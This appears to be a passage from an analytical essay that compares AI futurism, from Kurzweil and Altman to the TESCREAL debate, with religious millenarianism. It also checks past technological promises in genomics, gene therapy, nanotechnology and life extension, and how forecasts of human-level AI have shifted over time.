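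Lindsey also put the end within about forty years of the rebirth of Israel in 1948. Jesus had said that "this generation" would not pass away before these things happened, and Lindsey took that to mean the generation that saw Israel's rebirth.

Kurzweil's sequence begins with today's faster computers. People then upload their minds, superhuman intelligence takes over invention, and intelligence fills one region of the cosmos and eventually all of it. Kurzweil also considers John Smart's suggestion that an advanced civilisation might create a new universe and leave for it, an idea Cole-Turner finds "oddly reminiscent" of the Rapture.

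Cole-Turner concludes that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the great changes will come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. They differ mainly in the role they give human beings. Lindsey's believers can only accept Jesus and wait, and technology mostly makes their troubles worse. For Kurzweil, people build the machines that start the transformation. Cole-Turner warns against overstating this difference, because once Kurzweil's superhuman intelligence exists, it completes the transformation itself.

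Kurzweil and Lindsey both describe the future in stages, but this similarity partly reflects the choice of Lindsey for the comparison. Cole-Turner also discusses two other best-selling evangelicals, and neither offers a similar timetable. Rick Warren calls it "futile" to speculate about exactly when Christ will return, and Rob Bell describes heaven largely as a transformation of this world in which people take part. Dated stages are not specific to religion, since an engineer's plan for a moon landing has them too. The similarity in scale is more telling, because both Lindsey and Kurzweil expect the basic condition of the universe to change.

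### The checklist applied to Sam Altman

Thelot mentions the "contemporary emissaries" of Moravec and Kurzweil. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is an obvious candidate for that description. In September 2024 he published a short essay, *The Intelligence Age*. Pérez-Urbina (2025) analyzes 14 texts by AI executives and investors in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* and places Altman's essay among those that express the most faith in technology. The table shows how the essay answers the seven questions from the opening checklist.

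| Question | What Altman writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the promise extend to a whole community? | "Everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now." | Yes |
| Will it come true on earth, within history? | He expects shared prosperity and a repaired climate, with a space colony as well. | Yes |
| Is it due soon, and all at once? | Superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away, but its benefits will come incrementally. | Soon, but not suddenly |
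| Does it end the basic limits of human life? | He foresees the discovery of all of physics, but does not promise an end to death. | It eases them |
| Does it need a power beyond ordinary human effort? | People have made systems that can create ever more capable AI. | Yes |
| Is that power outside the people it saves? | People will use AI as a tool, and must first build enough chips and power supply. | Mostly no |
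| Does the date move? | He allows that superintelligence may take longer. | Too early to say |

Altman's essay shares two features with religious millenarianism, universal benefit and superhuman means, but lacks the sudden break and the victory over death. It is closer to progressive millennialism than to anything in Revelation. Even that label is uncertain, because Altman relies on a technical trend rather than a superhuman plan.

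Readers can disagree about whether AI or people do the saving in Altman's promise of prosperity. Pérez-Urbina argues that the promise gives the active role to AI and makes humanity "a passive beneficiary". But Altman goes on to credit people with the work, saying that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips. He also warns that if people build too little infrastructure, AI will be scarce, the rich will have most of it, and nations may fight over it. Prophets do not usually make salvation depend on infrastructure, but executives seeking investment have good reason to say that AI's benefits depend on it. Pérez-Urbina thinks that stories of this kind serve to justify enormous spending.

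Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, finds the religious element in how Altman divides up history. In SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), she notes that he calls society "a form of advanced intelligence" and thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, which makes the agrarian and industrial ages preparation for the age of AI. She compares this with the way believers in science once treated religion as a stage that humanity had outgrown. A sequence of ages also recalls Joachim of Fiore, though such a sequence need not involve salvation, since archaeologists divide prehistory into the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages.

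*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, sounds far more religious than Altman's essay but is no more millenarian in substance. Andreessen repeats "we believe" like a creed and holds that more technology can solve any material problem. He names the precautionary principle as an enemy, which is closer to a struggle between good and evil than anything in Moravec or Kurzweil. Yet he sets no date for a perfected world, relies on markets to keep working much as they do now, and says that techno-optimists are not utopians.

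### The charge of a secular religion

Becker makes the broader accusation that the technology industry has an "ideology of technological salvation", a phrase Kirkus Reviews quotes from *More Everything Forever*. Becker attributes this ideology to many venture capitalists and executives, and finds it in several movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, a community that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

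The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a similar group: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Torres calls the bundle "a new, secular religion" whose followers expect to build their own heaven on earth. Torres says its founders were atheists who missed the meaning and hope that religion used to provide.

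Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), an article in the magazine Asterisk, answers that the label lumps together people who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone and wants to halt the research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Brennan accepts that they share some premises, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that the future will get strange very quickly. But Republicans and Democrats also share premises, such as the right to vote, without having the same politics. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

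Brennan also denies that wishing for heaven on earth is suspicious in itself. Atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If a community that works for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is happy to favour religion.

Brennan is right that nobody can infer a person's hopes from membership of one of these groups. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen is weaker evidence against the comparison with millenarianism, because Christians who read the same Bible also disagreed about whether the millennium would come through catastrophe or steady work. The comparison depends on whether each person expects a collective rescue. Andreessen arguably does, but Yudkowsky's warning of extinction, taken alone, includes no such expectation.

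Whether hopes for AI count as religious depends on the definition of religion, and scholars define it very differently. Geraci uses David Chidester's definition, roughly the working out of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but so would much philosophy and science fiction. For Van Geuns, the term "secular religion" is "not a gotcha but a guidepost" to where people put their hopes. She also notes that Torres grew up among evangelicals who expected the apocalypse, and later joined and left the movements that Torres now attacks. That history could make Torres unusually good at recognising millenarian thinking, but it could also make Torres too quick to see it.

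### Where the match fails

The writers on AI have no god who makes promises, and Geraci finds that almost all of them reject the God of Judaism and Christianity. Cole-Turner describes Kurzweil's superintelligence as god-like, but in Kurzweil's account it appears at the end rather than existing from the beginning. Wessinger's wider definition, which requires only a superhuman agency, can include it. The grounds for confidence still differ, since Kurzweil extrapolates from a trend, while Lindsey trusted God to keep his promises.

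Hopes for AI also include no Last Judgment. In Lindsey's account, all the dead rise to face a judgment that fixes their fate forever. Moravec's market eliminates minds, but for poor earnings rather than wickedness. In the sects Cohn describes, salvation was for the faithful, whereas someone who scoffed at Altman's essay would share in the prosperity along with everyone else. These hopes are closer to the views of a Christian like Bell, who doubts that a loving God would create billions of people and send them to hell.

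Hopes for AI clearly differ from religious millenarianism at the start of the process, when human engineers can still decide what to build. This difference fades if superintelligence later acts on its own.

People can also inspect the mechanisms behind hopes for AI. A critic can measure the speed of chips, or ask whether a brain scan could capture what matters, and reject one step of the argument while accepting the others. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci acknowledges that Moravec and Kurzweil point to real technological achievements. Lindsey also offered evidence. He thought a prophet's record was the proper test and argued that the Bible's predictions about Jesus had come true, but no one can examine how Christ would put the atoms back together.

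Only part of Kurzweil's plan to resurrect his father can be tested. A chatbot that imitates his father's letters exists, and anyone with access to the letters could check how good the imitation is. Researchers could try to recover DNA from the grave. But no experiment could show that a perfect imitation would be Frederic Kurzweil himself, and the hope of resurrection depends on that.

### Popular authors, executives and researchers

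Geraci's evidence about working researchers is thin and does not show widespread belief. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although Moravec had worked there and many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*. In a survey he advertised on robots.net and elsewhere, 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one of the books he classes as Apocalyptic AI. The respondents were mainly hobbyists who chose to answer, and the figure does not show how many of them believed what they had read.

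In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers with a circulation of more than 385,000, ran a special report on the singularity. Most of the contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but nearly all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. Only two of the essays argued for the singularity. Geraci takes the report as proof that professionals now took the idea seriously, but it is better evidence that they had heard of it and mostly disagreed. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained that books about the singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops, but he was joking, so his remark doesn't show how common the books were.

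All this evidence dates from before the present AI companies became powerful, and it doesn't show what their staff believe now. Pérez-Urbina's study of the companies' leaders began with 19 executives and investors, selected the seven who had written most on the subject, and analysed two texts by each, all published between 2017 and 2025. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a better or even utopian future and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress.

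That result is less close to millenarianism than it sounds. Pérez-Urbina labelled the texts sentence by sentence, and a sentence saying that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind would count as both utopian and deterministic. The scheme does not record whether the change is sudden or whether it ends death. The leaders also differed widely. Altman and Andreessen were among the most enthusiastic, while a 2023 text by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was the most critical of relying on technology alone. Sundar Pichai of Google moved from mild caution in 2020 to strong enthusiasm in 2025.

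Becker's phrase therefore describes some prominent people better than the industry as a whole. One reviewer of *More Everything Forever*, quoted in Book Marks, objects that most technologists are less "blithe or blinkered" than Becker sometimes implies. Of the writers compared here, Kurzweil matches the religious pattern most closely. Moravec's vision shares its cosmic scale but offers people little comfort. Altman promises people a great deal, but not immortality.

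## What became of the promises made for genetic engineering and nanotechnology?

Kurzweil's hope of living indefinitely rests on genetics and nanotechnology as well as AI. Better medicine has to keep people alive until tiny machines can repair their bodies. Scientists and politicians have been making promises about both technologies for decades, so those promises can be compared with the results.

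The last question on the checklist is whether the date moves as it comes near, but a missed date can mean different things. People may keep a promise late and in a smaller form, redefine it so that something easier counts as keeping it, or put it off again with little to show. The last two are closer to what followers of a failed prophecy do.

### Eugenics

Bozeman's earliest case is eugenics, and its most openly religious version was a breeding programme at the Oneida Community, a Christian colony in New York State. The colony's leader, John Humphrey Noyes, matched couples by physical and spiritual qualities and called the practice "stirpiculture". According to CDAMM, he hoped to create the Kingdom of God through superior breeding, and participants considered themselves "martyrs to science". The colony folded in 1881, and people now remember it mainly for its silverware company.

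The wider eugenics movement followed Francis Galton, who held that people inherit character, and its supporters thought they could cure social inequality by stopping the "lower" classes from having children. American states passed sterilisation laws from 1907 onwards, and by 1976 surgeons had sterilised between 60,000 and 70,000 people, many without consent. Bozeman calls eugenics as a whole millenarian, a description that fits Noyes better than a legislator who wanted fewer people in asylums. Eugenics did not cure social inequality, even later than promised, and most supporters dropped it after the Nazis' crimes discredited it.

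### The genome in 2000

On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome, the complete set of human DNA. He stood with Francis Collins, who led the public Human Genome Project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced against it. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), Clinton predicted a revolution in the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". He thought it conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know the word "cancer" only as the name of a constellation. Venter saw "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

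Clinton set no deadline for his revolution, but Collins did. At a briefing later that morning, he predicted that within ten years people would be able to learn their genetic risk of common illnesses, and that in "another 15 or 20 years" there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" (*White House Press Briefing*, 2000).

In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) imagined John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, visiting his doctor in 2010. Fifteen genetic tests from a cheek swab show that John has six times the usual risk of lung cancer, which persuades him to quit smoking. Drugs chosen to suit his genes lower his risk of heart disease to normal. Collins was more cautious about new gene and drug therapies, which he said would generally take many more years of research.

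Some experts doubted the scenario from the start. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, replied that there was little investment in the studies the scenario would need. Collins nevertheless extended his forecasts to 2020 in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, written with McKusick and Jegalian.

| Promise | Due | What had happened by 2026 |
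|---|---|---|
| Read the whole genome (project's founders, 1990) | 2005 | Researchers had a draft in 2000 and declared the sequence finished in 2003. |
| Tests for the risk of common illnesses (Collins, 2000) | 2010 | Companies were selling them by then, though they predicted little. |
| Genetic tests as standard practice in prescribing many drugs (Collins and colleagues) | 2020 | Doctors use them for some drugs, but not for most common ones. |
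| A molecular profile of every tumour, with treatment to match (Collins and colleagues) | 2020 | Profiling is routine for some cancers, and many patients have no matching drug. |
| The potential for no cancer deaths (Venter, 2000) | "Our lifetimes" | Cancer still kills about 1,700 Americans a day, against Venter's figure of 2,000. |

The genome project finished ahead of schedule, and the cost of sequencing fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. People forecast the progress of these tools well but were much worse at forecasting cures. One reason is that the genetics of common diseases turned out to be far more complicated than researchers had expected. Collins and his co-authors thought that five to ten genes, "perhaps more", contributed to diabetes. Researchers then compared the DNA of large numbers of people with and without such diseases and found hundreds of variants for each, which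 together explained only a small part of the differences in who fell ill.

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) reproduced six of his own predictions from an old slide and judged that all had come true, with some caveats. But these predictions were much more modest than the story of John. They included tests for a dozen conditions and continued unequal access to genetic medicine. Collins admitted that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

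That summer he said many early predictions had been premature hype, according to Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010). He told Big Think he hoped he had never promised to overturn medicine in a year or two. At the White House, he had given a timeline of 15 or 20 years.

In 2000, Collins expected the transformation between 2015 and 2020. Ten years later, in HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10*, he put most of the revolution "in the next 10 to 20 years", or between 2020 and 2030. The new dates are five to ten years later than the old ones, though the two statements differ enough that this comparison is rough.

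### Joyner and Paneth's audit

In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), Michael Joyner, an anaesthesiologist at the Mayo Clinic, and Nigel Paneth, an epidemiologist, compared Collins's 1999 lecture with what had happened since. They concluded that the basic assumptions of "precision medicine", by then the usual name for treatment guided by a patient's genes, are unsound.

Joyner and Paneth found little support for the scenario of the imaginary John. Nobody had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, and John apparently kept smoking even though smoking multiplies that risk by 20 to 100. A review of 18 studies found no support for the claim that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risk. Trials of genetic tests for setting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that needs careful dosing, showed no benefit, and neither did a randomised trial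 that matched cancer drugs to patients' tumours. Joyner and Paneth could find no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health, and complained that the promotion "continues unabated".

Life expectancy is a harsh test, because a cure for a rare disease barely changes it. The article also dismissed the new drugs for cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease caused by a single faulty gene, as modest in effect and hugely expensive. That judgement was soon partly out of date. Later that year US regulators approved Trikafta, a combination of three drugs that was still very expensive but improved patients' breathing far more than the earlier ones had. The promise was kept for this disease, but patients waited thirty years after Collins helped find the gene in 1989 for a drug that worked well for most of them.

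Other defenders of precision medicine changed the definition. Rosen and Zeger define it in *Precision medicine* as the use of "modern measurement and analysis to improve each health decision". That may well be a better goal than the original, but it doesn't mention genes. Joyner and Paneth say that a tape measure and a bathroom scale often predict illness as well as DNA does. Under the wider definition, a doctor who used those tools well could almost claim to be practising precision medicine, so success by that standard wouldn't show whether the forecasts of 1999 were right.

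### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. In 1990 W. French Anderson, R. Michael Blaese and Kenneth Culver took immune cells from a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency, added a working copy of the gene she lacked, and returned the cells to her. Roberts reports in *Psst! Gene Therapy Research Lives* that she was alive and well at 16. She had also been taking the missing enzyme as a drug, so it is hard to say how much the new gene helped.

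By June 1995 a federal committee had approved 106 gene therapy trials, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $200 million a year on the field. A panel appointed by the NIH's director found that none of the trials had clearly shown a benefit to patients. In *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, Orkin and Motulsky (1995) blamed "overselling" by scientists and their sponsors for the widespread belief that gene therapy already worked. The panel also criticised companies for using trials to lure investors, as Brown reports in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*. Yet all its members believed in the long-term potential of gene therapy. They noted that bone marrow transplants had failed frequently for more than twenty years before becoming an accepted treatment.

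In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, joined a gene therapy safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had an inherited metabolic disorder, but diet and medication kept it under control, and he volunteered in order to help others. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* describes how researchers injected viruses carrying a new gene into an artery supplying his liver. His body reacted to the virus with severe inflammation, and he died.

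Soon afterwards French researchers announced that they had restored nearly normal immune systems in several children with another severe immune deficiency, which looked like the long-awaited success. But between 2002 and 2004, according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*, five of the 20 children in a European trial for such a deficiency developed leukaemia, because the virus had inserted itself beside a cancer-causing gene. *Gene therapy*, a review in the BMJ, says that early hopes of a quick revolution had "clearly been wrong".

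US regulators approved Luxturna, a gene therapy for a rare inherited form of blindness, in 2017, and Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Recent headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* cover the approval of a treatment for hearing loss and a successful late-stage trial against a rare swelling disorder. They also cover a crisis over a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, after several patients died.

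In 2025, doctors treated a baby boy with CPS1 deficiency, a disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. It affects about one person in 1.3 million, and *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* estimates that the form present from birth kills half of affected babies in early infancy. Researchers used base editing, a version of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA, to correct the boy's mutation. They designed and made the treatment within six months of his birth, and doctors gave him two doses by drip when he was about seven and eight months old. *CRISPR Technology* reports that he could then eat more protein, needed less medication and got through viral infections without an ammonia crisis.

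*Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* describes these results as early findings that suggest improvement, but a picture caption in The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) calls the baby "cured". Inflated expectations often begin with small differences like this. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* that in October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a way to approve similar therapies for patients who share a disease but not a mutation.

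Gene therapy arrived about two decades late and has helped far fewer people than promised. Joyner and Paneth say that researchers have largely abandoned the idea of using it against common diseases. The older hope of designing better people has hardly advanced. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. By June 2026 researchers were trying base editing on embryos in the laboratory, a prospect that, according to The Irish Times, has long alarmed bioethicists.

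### Drexler's assemblers

The American engineer Eric Drexler promised much more than the geneticists did. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he predicted "assemblers", devices that would build things by guiding chemical reactions one molecule at a time. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists the expected results as manufacturing without pollution, the colonisation of the solar system and "something approaching immortality". Drexler also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten all life on earth. He thought the technology was inevitable and urged society to prepare for it.

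By 2003 Drexler was describing desktop factories rather than swarms of tiny robots. Computers would control the work, conveyors would carry molecular parts, and small positioning devices would press the parts together so that they reacted, a step he called mechanosynthesis. To add carbon to a structure, for example, a device would push a reactive molecule into a strained chemical bond, twist it by 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding it to the tool, and pull to break the other.

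In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random, so some react in unwanted ways. A machine that held them in position would prevent most of these side reactions. It would also be fast, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. A factory made of such parts would be enormously productive for its weight, and it could also build more factories.

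### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his own work in nanotechnology. But he thought assemblers were impossible. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction by holding the atoms involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit in the space and would stick to the atoms they were supposed to release.

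Drexler answered that he had never proposed any fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, position molecules without them, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins. Smalley accepted this in the exchange that Baum introduces, but replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, where nobody could make steel or a silicon crystal. He wanted to hear about any other chemistry Drexler had in mind.

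Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, and that an engineer could choose reactions that worked reliably when a machine held the molecules. Smalley thought such reactions would form "a very, very short list". He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong result, just as nobody can make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children with stories of self-copying robots.

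Smalley's claim that enzymes need water was the weaker part of his case, since chemists had been running enzymes in other liquids since the 1980s. In Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler says that no scientist had been willing to endorse it. The New Atlantis (2004) went further, claiming that nobody had sustained any scientific case against Drexler's proposals. Even if that was true, his designs might still not work. Smalley's better question was how many reactions a machine could control. Drexler answered with calculations, but only experiments could have settled it.

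The physicist Richard Jones makes a stronger objection to Drexler's nanotechnology in *Against Transhumanism* (2016). At the molecular scale, heat keeps everything in constant motion, surfaces stick together, and small parts bend. Living cells cope because their machinery is soft and makes use of the jostling. Drexler's designs use rigid gears and conveyors, copied from machines large enough that these effects hardly matter. Jones thinks supporters of such devices badly underestimate the difficulties, though he does not claim the devices would break any law of physics.

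Forty years after Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built the assembler it described, though there has been some progress. In 2003, researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecules with moving parts. Drexler expected work on self-assembling molecules and engineered proteins to lead to an assembler. Both fields have flourished, but neither has yet led to anything like his factory.

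### A change of meaning

Drexler says he introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s to describe what assemblers could do. Others then applied it to all sorts of research on very small things, so he switched to "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

This redefinition also affected public funding. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law to fund nanotechnology. An earlier version called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes the industry spokesman Mark Modzelewski as saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

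The New Atlantis replied that lawmakers had Drexler's vision in mind when they voted for the money, not the stain-free trousers that industry was selling. If that is right, Drexler's bold promise helped raise funds for more modest work, whose supporters then disowned the promise. But the magazine was taking Drexler's side, and its claim about what lawmakers were thinking is hard to check.

The modest work has done a lot of good. Tiny particles of fat carried the genetic instructions in the Pfizer and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines, and similar particles carried the gene editor into the baby's liver in 2025. Researchers can fairly call this nanotechnology, but it does not fulfil the promise made in 1986.

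### Cryonics and longer lives

Revival from cryonic freezing would need machines like Drexler's, or something just as powerful. James Bedford, a college professor, became the first cryonics patient in 1967. Many early attempts failed because equipment broke down, money ran out or relatives went to court. According to CDAMM, American facilities held 250 people by 2014, and another 1,500 had signed up.

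Nobody has revived a cryonics patient. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, warmed them using iron nanoparticles and transplanted them successfully. This is progress, but a rat kidney is much simpler than a human brain. Cryonics companies set no date for revival, and patients can stay frozen in the meantime, so the promise can never be overdue. But revival depends on the companies staying in business and on people in the future wanting to revive the patients.

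Other advocates of life extension hope to avoid dying in the first place. The British researcher Aubrey de Grey describes ageing as a build-up of several kinds of damage that doctors could learn to repair. Each round of repairs would keep people alive long enough to receive the next, better round. This is the reasoning behind the "longevity escape velocity" that Kurzweil also predicts. In 2004 de Grey wrote for the BBC that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60, which would make that person about 82 now.

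Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, found that life expectancy at birth in the places where people live longest rose by about six and a half years between 1990 and 2019, and that the gains were slowing. The average gain was less than three months per year, while escape velocity requires more than a year per year. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will reach 100.

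De Grey can reply that past trends are a poor guide to the effects of treatments that do not exist yet, and Olshansky and colleagues accept that slowing the ageing process itself would change the outlook. The figures therefore show that escape velocity has not begun, but they do not rule it out. Kurzweil cannot use this reply as easily, because he usually argues by extending trends. The trend in lifespans is against him, so he has to assume that the trend in computing will override it.

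Some forecasters avoid the problem by leaving out the date. In 2022 a consultancy called the Future Today Institute predicted that "synthetic biology will make aging a treatable pathology". The philosopher Nicholas Agar and the writer Stuart Whatley point out in the magazine UnHerd that the consultancy gave no timeline, so nobody can show that the prediction was wrong (Whatley and Agar, 2025).

### Why promises grow and shrink

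Sociologists of expectations study why technological promises so often follow this course, and what effects a promise has before anyone knows whether it will come true. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argues that expectations attract money and bring researchers, companies and officials together around something that does not exist. Scientists who compete for funds therefore have a reason to promise more than their rivals. Harro van Lente, a co-author, observed that once others accept a promise, it becomes a requirement. The scientists must then deliver, or explain why they need more time or a different goal.

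Gene therapy fits this account well. Companies needed investors before they had a treatment, so they presented early trials as signs of success. When the results disappointed, the 1995 panel asked everyone to be "more restrained" in public, and the NIH kept funding the research. Expectations can also grow as people repeat them. Collins warned in his lecture about how long new therapies would take, but Clinton gave no such warning in his speech.

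People can also inflate a promise without meaning to. Whatley and Agar describe a "horizon bias", a tendency to think that technological goals are closer than they are. The bias is strongest when someone can list the steps to the goal. Collins published a diagram in 1999 with arrows from the mapping of genes to new treatments, and Drexler had his own sequence of stages. Each step was plausible, but neither man could know how long any of them would take.

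A forecast can be right even if the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. The leaders of the genome project also needed money from Congress, and they finished early. But competition for funds and ordinary optimism can lead to missed dates even when nobody is hoping for salvation, so the delays in genetics are poor evidence of a religious impulse. Cryonics is harder to explain this way, because its customers are not applying for grants and are paying to be preserved until a revival for which nobody has given a date.

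## Have the predicted dates for human-level AI kept receding?

People have joked for decades that human-level AI is twenty years away and always will be. If they are right, AI gets a yes on the last question of the checklist, whether the date moves as it comes near. Two simple numbers can test the joke. The horizon of a forecast is the predicted year minus the year in which someone makes the prediction. Slippage is how far the predicted year moves for each year that passes:

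slippage = (new predicted year − old predicted year) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

Suppose that in 2000 someone predicts human-level AI for 2020. If in 2010 the same person predicts it for 2030, the date has slipped ten years in ten years, so slippage is 1 and the horizon is still twenty years, as in the joke. If the person still says 2020, slippage is 0 and the horizon has shrunk to ten years. If the person now says 2015, slippage is −0.5, because the date has moved five years earlier. A slippage above 1 means that the horizon grows as time passes.

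Collins's revolution in medicine, whose date moved five to ten years later between 2000 and 2010, had a slippage of between 0.5 and 1.

The formula only makes sense if both forecasts are about the same event and express the same confidence, since the year by which something has a 10 per cent chance comes well before the year by which it has a 50 per cent chance. It is most informative when the same people make both forecasts. It measures how far forecasts are revised rather than how accurate they are, so someone who names a date and refuses to change it has a slippage of 0 until the prediction fails.

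### The record since 1950

The best-known predictions had very different horizons.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Horizon in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | By 2000, a machine will fool 30 per cent of questioners in a short conversation. | 50 | About 25 years late |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | By 1967, a computer will beat the world chess champion. | 10 | 30 years late |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | By 1985, machines will be able to do any work a man can do. | 20 | Failed |
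| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | Human-level AI will arrive between 1973 and 1978. | 3 to 8 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030. | 12 to 37 | Open until 2030 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Computers will match human intelligence by 2029. | 30 | Open until 2029 |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by 2028. | 17 | Open until 2028 |

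Simon's and Minsky's predictions are the sceptics' best evidence. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, written about 2014, calls these two giants of the field the "worst offenders" among AI researchers who tried to predict the future. Simon's chess prediction eventually came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Minsky's figure comes from a *Life* magazine article that he later said had misquoted him.

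Turing made a more modest prediction, that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from a person after five minutes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats this as the field's first dated forecast. Language models passed tests of this kind in the 2020s, but fooling people for five minutes requires much less ability than doing all human work.

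Lists of failed predictions often include the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, although it set no date for human-level AI. It suggested that ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge this forecast "wildly inaccurate" but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who told AI researchers that their methods would fail, was much closer to the truth, so expertise was a poor guide to whose forecast to believe.

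Vinge did not claim to know how anyone would build a superhuman machine. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his first published statement on the subject, from 1983, in which he said that the technical process could not yet be predicted and that this was "not important". His date is hard to check before it arrives because he named few intermediate steps that might fail. The paper also describes a much older prediction, made in 1909 by the American historian Henry Adams. He extended a trend in coal production to the growth of human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction failed, although progress in 2025 was fast.

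The famous predicted dates for human-level AI did recede between 1965 and 1999. In 1965 Simon predicted it for 1985, and in 1999 Kurzweil predicted it for 2029. The date moved 44 years later over a span of 34 years, or about 1.3 years for each year that passed.

However, this calculation compares two different men, and Simon was unusually optimistic for his time. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey in 1973, three years after Minsky's supposed remark. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more, until at least 2023. Their caution has held up well, but people remember Minsky, and judging the field by its boldest predictions makes it seem more foolish than it was.

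### Forecasters who kept their dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029. He still gave that date in 2024, so his prediction had not receded in 25 years. The date was 30 years away when he first gave it and is now three years away. In 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a long and demanding version of Turing's test by 2029. Since 2005 he has given 2045 as the date of the singularity, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge.

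Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He repeated that estimate in 2023, so his date had not slipped either.

The joke is false for Kurzweil and Legg, who have kept their dates as those dates have come closer. Each could be publicly proved wrong within a few years. This does not make them good forecasters, because a fixed date can come from stubbornness as easily as from a sound method. Hal Lindsey also tied his prediction to a fixed period, the generation after 1948.

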